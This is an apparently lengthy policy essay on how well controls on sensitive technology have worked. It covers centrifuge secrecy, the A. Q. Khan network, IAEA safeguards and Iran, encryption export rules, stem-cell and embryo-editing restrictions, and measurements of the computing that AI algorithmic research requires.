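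Much of the knowledge had already spread. German scientists had published their work on gas flow and on linking centrifuges together. The Soviet Union had developed the best design with the help of captured scientists, including Gernot Zippe, who later brought the ideas to the United States. Then somebody leaked the secrecy talks to a trade publication, and by October the story was on the front pages of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, so governments' attempt to hide centrifuges led more people to hear about them.

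West Germany classified its new work anyway, and the Dutch followed in early 1961. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had expected controls to "hold the line" only for a while but thought them worth trying. The arrangement lasted about 15 years before a serious theft, partly because most of the advanced work outside the Soviet Union took place in four friendly countries and few people knew the details. By the end of 1966, only about 600 Americans in government and industry had held clearances for centrifuge technology, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. Even so, a US task force reported around 1967 that a country might make significant progress from unclassified information alone.

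### What Khan stole and sold

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. Pakistan also needed machine tools, materials and electronics, so Khan and his associates bought them through secret networks of suppliers. In the 1980s and 1990s Khan's organisation used its contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, and it later supplied Libya and North Korea.

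Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that A. Q. Khan's theft and sale of centrifuge designs slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though most accounts treat it as a disaster for nuclear controls. The stolen plans were for a complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned. They contained errors and omissions and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped work on a simpler centrifuge to pursue the stolen design, which took six years to complete, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average. Khan's customers then faced the same difficulties as Pakistan, and some of the parts they received were used and broken.

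The shared design also made the customers easier to watch, because they all needed the same components and intelligence agencies knew which orders to look for. American and British agencies had learned of the shipments to Libya by 2000. In 2003 they tracked a cargo from the factory and had the German-owned ship carrying it, the *BBC China*, intercepted.

Montgomery's argument is convincing for Libya and plausible for Iran, but weaker for Pakistan and North Korea. The two-year average does not show how long Pakistan would have needed to finish its own simple centrifuge, and Pakistan did get the bomb. North Korea chose a better Pakistani centrifuge than Iran and Libya had, and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery points out that North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan had not made it happen sooner. But the centrifuges have since helped North Korea build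 a larger arsenal.

### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

Stolen plans may hinder a government more than they help. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) argues that nearly every country could now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, once advised the US State Department.

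Kemp's study traces the history of 21 centrifuge programmes in twenty countries. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and an analysis of what the machine requires. Kemp also drew on formerly secret American and British studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports the main result, that 14 countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", a level that many or most developing countries could probably reach today. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes that 13 of the 20 countries had no outside help and that several of the others could have managed without it.

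According to Kemp, technology was a real barrier until the 1970s and 1980s. The centrifuge then stayed the same while ordinary engineering caught up, as workshops all over the world acquired tools that had once been state of the art. A control on a fixed technology therefore weakens even if nobody steals anything, just as a fixed limit on FLOP would.

However, Kemp studied only countries that had centrifuge programmes, so the study omits any government that export controls may have persuaded never to start one. The record shows that countries which try to build centrifuges usually succeed, but it provides little evidence of how many decided against trying.

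A small centrifuge plant is also hard to find. It uses little electricity, takes up little space and holds little uranium, whereas a diffusion plant can need as much power as a city. Burr quotes a 1961 report by A. E. Cameron, a chemist at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, which rated the chances of locating a deliberately hidden centrifuge plant as "very poor".

Montgomery points out that detection has improved since 1961. Anyone can now buy satellite images, and a building full of centrifuges still gives off heat, which probably exposed North Korea's secret enrichment site at Kangson. Orders for special metals can also reveal a programme, but not if a country makes simple centrifuges from ordinary materials. Kemp considers that route the easiest, and it is also the hardest to detect. Khan's customers were caught partly because they took a different route.

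### Motives and supply controls

Kemp concludes that governments should worry less about access to technology and more about the reasons a country would want the bomb, such as security threats and prestige. Most countries that learned to build centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never went on to make weapons. Kemp thinks they usually valued good economic and political relations with countries such as the United States more than having weapons.

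In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are only nine today. Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany each explored the idea of a bomb and went no further, which Montgomery attributes largely to weak motives. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* makes a related case about civilian nuclear power, but notes that several countries now developing it, such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, have security problems that might tempt them to seek weapons.

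The Non-Proliferation Treaty may also have reduced the temptation to build nuclear weapons, but simple statistics exaggerate its effect. Jenkins listed five countries outside the treaty in 2014: Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan. All but South Sudan had nuclear weapons. Of the roughly 190 members, only the five recognised powers had them, and only nine countries had ever come under suspicion of secret nuclear work after joining. But governments that wanted a bomb had good reason to stay out, and North Korea joined and then left. Isolating the treaty's effect would require comparing members and non-members with similar enemies and similar industry. There are few such pairs, because nearly every country joined.

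Kemp would keep supply controls. They make high-performance centrifuges harder to build and obstruct other routes to a weapon. They also slow countries down by forcing them to solve their own engineering problems, and they add to the difficulties of governments that run research badly, such as Libya's and possibly Iraq's.

Kemp treats this last group as small, but it may be the most important one. Montgomery cites research suggesting that personalist dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the state, pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often because they manage the work badly. Libya tried to get centrifuges and couldn't make them work. Supply controls could still stop Libya even if they would barely slow Sweden, which could build a centrifuge but didn't want a bomb. Kemp may be right that most countries can get past the controls, but the controls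 may still be worth having if the countries that seek a bomb tend to be the ones that can't.

The same reasoning would favour controls on AI if the governments or groups most likely to misuse it were also the most dependent on foreign chips. That is much less clear than in the nuclear case, because some of the countries that most worry other governments have excellent AI researchers and large industries.

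### The limits of counting

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, a little more than two per site on average. In a 2025 speech to the United Nations, the agency's head put the material under safeguards at more than 240,000 significant quantities. A loss of one ten-thousandth of that would be 24 significant quantities. For 2024, the agency drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 countries where it applied safeguards. Some of the rest have an outdated agreement for countries with little nuclear material, which the IAEA says limits verification too much to support any conclusion.

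Measurement errors at a plant that processes plutonium in bulk can hide far more than the single significant quantity in the earlier example. If the operator measures the same 8 tonnes a year only to within 1%, the annual accounts are uncertain by

0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg,

which is ten significant quantities. The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. Treat the 80 kg as one standard deviation, and suppose the inspectors tolerate a false alarm in one year out of twenty. They should raise an alarm only when the missing amount exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. For a 90% chance that a real theft sets off the alarm, the thief would have to take about

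(1.645 + 1.282) × 80 kg ≈ 234 kg,

or 29 significant quantities.

Closing the accounts every month helps inspectors detect sudden thefts, but not slow ones. The plant handles about 667 kg a month, so the monthly uncertainty is 6.7 kg, and by the same calculation inspectors would reliably notice a sudden theft of about 20 kg. A thief who took 0.7 kg a month could go unnoticed and have a significant quantity within a year. If the measurement errors are random, they partly cancel when the monthly results are added up, and the uncertainty over twelve months falls to 6.7 × √12, or about 23 kg. But if one instrument always reads 1% too high, the errors don't cancel and the uncertainty is 80 kg again.

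This is why cameras, seals and inspectors who watch the process matter so much at such plants. Chips would be easier to account for because an inspector can count them, but the inspector would have to estimate how much computing they had done, as with the plutonium in the pipes.

### Iraq, North Korea and Libya

Iraq showed how much inspectors could miss when a government kept its secret work away from declared sites. It was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited throughout the 1980s while it was secretly trying to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, a method that uses large magnets. The Manhattan Project had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb, but Burr notes that the 1961 Oak Ridge report dismissed it as too inefficient for anyone to consider seriously. Outsiders learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The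 UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons work under inspection and kept sanctions in place.

The discovery led the agency to begin work on undeclared material in 1993, and it also led to the Additional Protocol of 1997 and stronger export controls. But looking harder for hidden programmes can produce false alarms. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the US government presented an Iraqi order for aluminium tubes as evidence of a new centrifuge programme. Montgomery notes that the tubes were for rocket motors.

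In 1992, inspectors' measurements indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused them access to two suspect sites, and the agency reported the country to the Security Council the next year. North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production, but it announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. Inspectors had warned other governments 14 years before the test, so the failure was in what those governments could agree to do and what North Korea would accept.

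The enrichment programme came to light through aluminium tubes that North Korea had ordered, whose dimensions matched those of a Pakistani centrifuge. North Korea later gave the US government samples of the tubes to show that they were harmless, but the samples had traces of highly enriched uranium. Montgomery thinks governments could have constrained the programme if they had handled the first clue better.

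In Libya, intelligence agencies deserve the credit, as they had penetrated Khan's network. They waited about three years after learning of the shipments and stepped in when the network seemed dangerous. Libya gave up its programme at the end of 2003 as part of a deal with the United States and Britain. According to Montgomery, Libya was fairly easy to persuade because it had no working enrichment plant to lose and may always have meant the programme partly as a bargaining chip. Libya is therefore a poor guide to how a government with a successful programme would respond.

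### Iran since 2002

Iran hid its centrifuge programme for more than 15 years. According to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, nongovernmental sources revealed it in August 2002, and Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two enrichment plants.

Enforcement began with the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says that the IAEA's board first referred Iran to the Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and, when Iran refused, imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the sanctions, but they returned in 2025. Other countries also turned to sabotage, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus. Montgomery points out that what they had learned about Khan's centrifuges helped them.

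Inspectors had lost some of their access in Iran before the bombing began. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures that September, but Iran cancelled that deal in November. The war resumed on 28 February 2026.

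The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) sets out what inspectors know about Iran's 22 declared facilities and its uranium. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* and The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describe a later IAEA report, dated 13 November, by which time little had changed.

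| | What inspectors knew before | What they could verify by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg in June 2025, of which they had verified 432.9 kg | Neither its condition nor its location |
| Less enriched uranium, also stored as a gas compound | 8,599.6 kg in June 2025 | Neither its condition nor its location |
| Seven bombed facilities that had held nuclear material | Contents and design, from inspections up to June 2025 | Only what satellite images show |
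| A fourth enrichment plant | That Iran had declared it; a first examination was due in June 2025 | Nothing; they do not know exactly where it is |
| Bushehr nuclear power station | Regular inspections | Inspected in June and September 2026 |
| Other facilities undamaged in June 2025 | Visits to all but one by February 2026, as Newsday reported | No access since the war resumed |
| Stock of centrifuges | No access to the workshops since February 2021 | Not how many there are, or whether Iran is making more |

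The International Atomic Energy Agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, which is different from finding that it has. Before the June 2025 attacks, the agency's inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. By November 2026, they had been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium for about 17 months, against the agency's target of one month.

Satellites fill only a small part of the gap. The agency has seen vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but satellite images can't show what the vehicles are carrying. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the most enriched uranium is still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Without the Additional Protocol, the agency also cannot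 give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared plants, which is the harder question if Kemp is right about how easily a country can hide one.

The board referred Iran to the Security Council again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and both can veto any Council action, so the Arms Control Association thinks action is unlikely. The Council imposed repeated sanctions on Iran from 2006 but can now do very little, although the evidence that Iran is not meeting its obligations is at least as strong as it was then.

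The strikes did more physical damage than sanctions, destroying or badly damaging three enrichment plants, but the outside world also lost most of its knowledge of what remained. Iran now says that safe access to the bombed sites is physically impossible and that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens it. Its president has offered to allow verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The IAEA replies that a safeguards agreement still applies during a war, but it has no way to make Iran admit its inspectors.

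Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The US State Department has since offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran says this could tempt inspectors to spy for Washington. The IAEA's head has promised to protect confidential information. Vaynman and Volpe thought governments accepted nuclear inspections because the inspections expose few secrets beyond the nuclear industry. But a government that expects to be bombed may keep inspectors out to hide the location of its nuclear material.

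## What happened when countries restricted other kinds of research differently

Governments have disagreed much more about encryption, research on human embryos and editing embryos' genes than about nuclear safeguards. Comparing strict countries with permissive ones gives some idea of how a national restriction affects a field, although governments don't choose their rules at random.

### American encryption exports

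In the 1990s Americans could use any encryption at home but needed a licence to export the stronger kinds. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Until 1996 the US government classed products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Late that year the government moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department and began to allow exports with 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values as 40-bit keys. In return, manufacturers had to submit plans for products that allowed data to be recovered without the user's own key.

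The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says encryption controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that they would be able to read less foreign traffic in the long run, so the eventual spread of strong encryption doesn't by itself show that the controls failed.

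*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms with longer keys than the 56-bit standard of the time, and on average the foreign products were about as good as American ones. The researchers found the products by posting requests on mailing lists and searching the web and trade magazines. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against US controls on encryption exports, partly funded the survey.

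Some foreign companies benefited from the American rules. Brokat, a German company, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. A committee advising the US government reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European internet banking market, although encryption brought in a tenth of its revenue or less. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program that sent traffic from American browsers limited to 40-bit encryption through its own 128-bit encryption.

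So a determined buyer could get strong encryption outside the United States by 1999. The count is much weaker evidence of what the controls did, because nobody knows how many foreign products there would have been without them, and it gives a program with ten users the same weight as a browser with millions. Hoffman and colleagues also summarise a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. It found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. If so, the controls mainly affected people who used whatever software came with their computer. The same study found that every major producer of commercial encryption restricted exports to some extent, so other countries don't show what would have happened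 without controls either.

The United States relaxed its encryption export rules in January 2000. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies still had to submit products for review before selling them and report exports afterwards. The government also kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

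Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the count and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. There were fewer foreign products than in 1999, but they came from more countries. Schneier and colleagues think fewer products are needed now that anyone can download one from anywhere, and they stress that both surveys missed some. They also write that the 1999 survey showed the controls had done nothing to reduce availability, which a count alone can't show. But the foreign industry still existed 16 years after the United States relaxed its rules, so the rules were probably not the main reason for it.

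Encryption software is also easy to move. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, and at least three projects in France, Germany and Tanzania continued developing its code. The same year, Silent Circle, which makes encrypted phones and messaging, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland. Schneier and colleagues conclude that if a government required backdoors in domestic products, competent criminals would switch to foreign ones, and the law would mostly affect people who had no reason to switch. Encryption software is close to the one-discovery model, since it can be copied for free and runs on an ordinary computer.

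### When publishing counted as exporting

The export rules also applied to researchers who weren't selling anything. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that he needed one for the program, for a set of instructions in English and for the academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper after Bernstein sued in 1995.

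*Bernstein v. USDOJ*, a 1999 opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, describes how the later Commerce Department rules treated source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Putting encryption code on the internet counted as exporting it, unless the author took precautions against access from abroad. The rules exempted code printed on paper but not the same code on a floppy disk, and the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. Exemptions for published material and basic research covered other software but not encryption software.

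The court ruled in May 1999, with one judge dissenting, that these rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred a case to the President, and no court could review the outcome.

According to cr.yp.to, Bernstein's website, the court withdrew the decision so that eleven judges could rehear the case, and the government added a large exception to the rules before they could. In October 2002 the government backed away from its remaining rules in court, and the judge dismissed the case because there was no longer a concrete dispute to settle. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a blog post, says the government relaxed rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The law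 professor Peter Junger brought a similar suit in Ohio. LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* reproduces a comment in which he points out that the appeal ruling in that suit still stands and is the leading one for treating programs as protected speech.

Bernstein's case therefore left open whether the American government may require a licence to publish code. The government dropped most of the rule rather than have the courts settle the question. The rule had required the same licence for selling a product and publishing an idea, and it was much harder to defend when applied to publishing. The government of a country without strong constitutional protection for speech would not have had this problem.

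### A request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the American government again tried to slow work on cryptography, this time with a request instead of controls. The earlier controls had covered tools for keeping secrets, but the government was now worried about AI systems that find ways to break those tools. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the AI company's researchers used one of its models to improve attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a simplified version of the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

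At the end of November, Anthropic published theoretical results on the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the company had first shown the results privately to several cryptographers. A review group of cryptographers found that the new attack would take more computation than known attacks.

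The government was worried about a different, unpublished discovery. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit this kind of research to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that somebody had made a new and valid discovery, but he saw no immediate danger.

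Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports a joint statement that the companies issued on 5 December. They had found the weaknesses independently and told the government promptly. They had restricted access to their findings but announced no pause, arguing that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, published that month by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, also supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

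The companies have a commercial interest in continuing, but their experience supports the argument. If two developers found weaknesses separately, a third with a comparable model could probably do so too. But both are American companies with some of the world's most capable models, so their experience doesn't show how soon a developer abroad would catch up.

Even a short pause in research might give websites and banks time to replace weak encryption before someone else finds the same flaws. American security agencies called for rapid upgrades on 2 December. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they would move away from P-256, a widely used encryption standard. But a pause could also stop researchers from finding further flaws that need fixing. While the discovery remains secret, outsiders can't judge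 whether a pause would be more likely to help or hurt.

### Federal money for embryonic stem cells

Researchers have measured how a restriction affected the amount of research on embryonic stem cells. These cells come from early human embryos and can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. The laboratory used money from a biotechnology company because the congressional ban on funding the destruction of embryos made federal support doubtful.

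In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing stem-cell lines but not for creating or studying new ones. A line is a population of cells grown continuously in a laboratory from one original source. State and private money remained unrestricted. The decision opened the first clear route to federal funding, but scientists had hoped for more. Mouse cells had also contaminated most of the approved lines. A laboratory that also wanted to use new lines had to keep that work physically and organisationally separate from anything federally funded.

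Britain, Israel, Sweden and Singapore had permissive rules on embryonic stem cell research. Germany allowed research on existing cell lines but not the creation of new ones, while Austria, Ireland and Italy allowed neither.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much human embryonic stem cell research the United States lost. They compared the field with RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, because science was spreading to other countries anyway and a simple count of American papers would not show the loss. RNA interference also took off after an American breakthrough in 1998, but no new policy affected it. They counted how often later papers from the United States and from elsewhere cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference each year.

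As an invented example, suppose foreign papers that build on the stem-cell work rise from 100 to 200 a year, while American ones rise from 100 to 120. American output has grown by a factor of 1.2 and foreign output by a factor of 2, a ratio of 0.6. If American and foreign work on RNA interference grew equally fast, the ratio there is 1, and the American shortfall in stem cells is 40%. But if American work on RNA interference also lagged, with a ratio of 0.8, part of the stem-cell lag would have happened anyway, and the shortfall is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 25%.

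By this method, American stem-cell work was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and an average of 29% below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Researchers at the 25 leading American universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then caught up almost completely, while those at other institutions recovered only in part. Furman and colleagues attribute this largely to private money, which the best-known universities could raise more easily. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. Still, raising the funds and building separate laboratories took a few years. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California said he had limited work in the field because these arrangements took so much time and money from other projects.

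Foreign partners also helped. The number of papers by purely American teams fell the most. The number that Americans wrote with colleagues abroad dropped in 2001, but the policy had no visible effect on it after that. State money came too late to start the recovery. Several states, including California, promised funds, but the first state to pay out research grants, New Jersey, did not do so until December 2005. By 2007, scientists had received only a small part of what the states had approved.

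The estimates are less certain than they look. Papers take roughly six months to a year to appear, so scientists had started most of the 2001 papers before the August announcement. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged scientists. That is plausible, but it would mean the policy itself did not cause the whole fall. The comparison field, RNA interference, also grew unusually fast. Papers citing its founding work rose from fewer than 1,000 in 2000 to more than 5,000 in 2004. When Furman and colleagues instead compared human embryonic stem cell research with research on adult and animal stem cells, only the fall of 2002–2003 stood out. They trust that comparison less because scientists could easily switch from one kind of stem cell to another. A further comparison with ordinary papers from the same journals gave results similar to the main ones.

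The study also measures the American position relative to other countries, not the amount of research worldwide. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the policy instead increased total funding by prompting states, companies and donors to step in. Furman and colleagues found no significant change in worldwide stem-cell output relative to RNA interference, so their results don't settle whether the world ended up with more or less of this research.

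### Editing embryos that become children

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed laws, guidelines and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Of those, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. Governments agreed less about laboratory research on edited embryos that are never implanted. Twenty-three countries prohibited it, 11 explicitly permitted it, and most had no specific rule.

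These totals count both criminal laws and guidelines, which can carry much weaker penalties. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but carried little penalty. The authorities acted once the work was public, and in December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. By then a third child had been born from an edited embryo. China later changed its criminal law, and since March 2021 implanting an edited human embryo has been punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

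Since the end of 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve clinical trials, from considering any that involve a heritably modified embryo. The United States has no criminal ban, so private companies can edit embryos in the laboratory where state law allows, but they cannot lawfully use them to start a pregnancy.

John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, got around the American rules when he used a related technique that replaces faulty mitochondria. These are cell structures that carry a little DNA of their own. His team prepared the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, and a boy was born in 2016. The FDA later told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure.

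Start-ups have since considered doing the same with genome editing. Preventive, an American company, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe, even though no country explicitly allows the use of edited embryos to produce a child. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that November that the company had looked into working in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, one of the five with exceptions in the survey by Baylis and colleagues. A smaller company, Bootstrap Bio, has considered Honduras. These are early steps, and Preventive says it will not go ahead unless the research shows that editing is safe.

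### Funding limits and criminal bans

The encryption controls moved some business abroad and may have weakened the protection most people used, but they apparently did little to stop anyone who wanted strong encryption from getting it. The stem-cell policy reduced American research in the field for a few years and shifted it towards rich universities and international teams. Births of genome-edited babies stayed very rare, and no other team announced one in the seven years after He Jiankui did. The law alone probably doesn't explain this, because most scientists in the field also thought the technique was unsafe.

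The effect of a funding limit depends largely on how quickly others replace the public money. If the government withdraws half of a field's funding and donors replace a fifth of the loss, the field is 40% short. If donors later replace four fifths, it is 10% short. Embryonic stem-cell research was a small field, to which the federal government gave about $24 million in 2005, so a few large gifts made a difference. Companies pay for most large AI projects, so withdrawing public money would hardly affect them.

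Donors can't make up for a criminal ban, which also makes hospitals, universities and employees afraid to take part. But the ban normally applies only inside the country, and offences can't be punished unless somebody discovers them. He Jiankui wanted recognition for his work, which helped the authorities, whereas a company that kept its methods secret would be harder to catch. Nearly universal rules leave fewer places to go, but a clinic needs only one willing country and may still find it, as Zhang did in Mexico.

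How easily researchers can leave also depends on what their work requires. Encryption programmers needed only a computer and somewhere to host the code. Stem-cell researchers needed cells and laboratories, so many worked with foreign colleagues who already had them. Someone who wants to edit embryos for a pregnancy needs only a few clinics and willing parents. None of these fields needed anything comparable to the 100,000 advanced chips in the scale model, so how easily people got round national rules is better evidence about restricting AI research ideas than about restricting very large training runs.

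## Measurements of how much computing AI research needs

AI research could move abroad as easily as encryption did if finding a better method takes only a few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to measure from published papers how much computing such research takes. Barnett listed 36 methods that went into Llama 3, from the American company Meta, DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the predecessors of both models. Both companies released the weights and described the training in detail. All 36 methods concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text.

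### What 36 methods cost to find

For each method, Barnett found the paper that introduced it and added up the FLOP for every model the researchers had trained, including versions trained only for comparison. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips. Some researchers supplied missing figures by email, but several entries stayed blank.

The table lists four of the methods to illustrate the range. Its last column converts Barnett's FLOP figures into running time on a single H100 at 40% of its peak speed.

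| Method | What it does | Speed of the chips, in H100s | Experiments in the paper | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into pieces for the model | 0.02 | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 6 hours |
| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of nearly all current language models | 0.09 | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 28 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Does part of the Transformer's arithmetic with less memory traffic | 2.5 | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 18 days |
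| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the data needed for training among many chips | 50 | Negligible | Not applicable |

Nine of the 36 methods took negligible FLOP. Several of these get the same mathematical result more efficiently, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to confirm that they work. Such methods may still need many chips at once, as ZeRO did.

Barnett then counted how many methods researchers could have developed under a limit on computing. A cap of eight H100 chips, which fit in one server, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap on total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. Barnett concludes that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for this kind of research. The count probably overstates the effect of a cap, since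 a researcher with eight chips can run a 16-chip experiment by taking twice as long.

However, the FLOP used per method rose by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), leaving out methods with negligible FLOP. The speed of the hardware rose by a factor of 2.14 a year. Computing power per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If FLOP and hardware speed keep growing at these rates until 2028, the median method will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, which could do that much work in a month. A cap of eight H100s would then rule out far more than half of new methods. But Barnett's trend is based on what researchers used, and they may have used more chips simply because they had more.

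The largest omission is failed experiments, which rarely appear in papers. If researchers tried ten ideas for each one they published, and each took a similar amount of computing, developing a method would take ten times as much computing as Barnett estimated. At the growth rate Barnett found, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years.

Barnett also counted only the first paper on each method. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so someone has to test it on a large model before a company risks an expensive training run on it. That test often appears in a later paper, which the estimate leaves out. Barnett's figures are therefore a lower limit on the computing researchers used. The research may have needed less than these figures, because researchers who were short of chips would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

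The list also leaves out any methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret, and it gives every method the same weight. If most of the valuable methods were in the half that needed more than eight H100s, a cap would be much more effective than the count suggests.

### Methods that save more on larger clusters

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods made the pretraining of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of individual methods to try to find out which ones had produced this gain. Most of the researchers were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

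The researchers first took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform equally well. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the Transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so their savings partly overlap. With other researchers' estimates for untested methods added, the total saving for small models was still below a factor of 100.

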